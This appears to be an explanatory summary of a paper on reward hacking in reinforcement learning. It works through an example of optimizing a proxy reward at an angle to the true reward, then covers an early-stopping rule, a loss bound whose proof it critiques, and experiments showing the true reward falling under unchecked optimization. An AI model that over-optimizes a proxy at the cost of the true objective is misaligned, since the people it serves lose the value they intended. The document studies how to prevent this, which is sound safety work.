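In the workshop θ is 39°. Choosing every action with a coin toss gives the owner a true value of 95.9 from the sound state. Moving from there straight along R̂ raises the true value to 102.1, where the policy stops running worn machines and the path meets an edge of the solid. Following the edge would lead to pure hard running and lower the true value to 99. On the edge cos φ is 0.38, which is less than sin θ at 0.63, so under the rule the owner stops at 102.1 and loses 7.9 instead of 11.

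The paper also states a bound on the loss after stopping. For rewards of length 1, it is

loss ≤ D − ℓ cos θ,

where D is the largest distance between two points of the solid and ℓ is the distance between the first and last policies. The idea is that D limits the total gain available and ℓ cos θ is the gain already made. But the proof assumes that R rises at the rate cos θ along the whole path, which is certain only before the first turn. If the owner continues to pure hard running, the formula credits the path with a true gain of 12.2, when it is actually 3.1. The bound still holds in this case, because D greatly overstates what there is to gain.

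The experiments covered 30,400 combinations of environment and reward across gridworlds, randomly generated MDPs and tree-shaped MDPs. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. With the correct θ, the stopping rule prevented the fall every time.

Early stopping gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. The rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ could fall, and in many runs the true reward would have kept rising. In the random MDPs the mean loss was about 10 per cent but the median was only about 0.1 per cent, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss. In gridworlds with a cliff, the median loss was above 40 per cent. Losses tended to be smaller when θ was small.

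The rule also depends on a correct upper limit for θ. If the limit is too low, the true reward can fall as far as it would without early stopping, and if it is too high, the planner stops sooner than necessary. The paper suggests estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Occupancies are also hard to compute in large problems, where estimates from simulated runs can be noisy and take a lot of computation.
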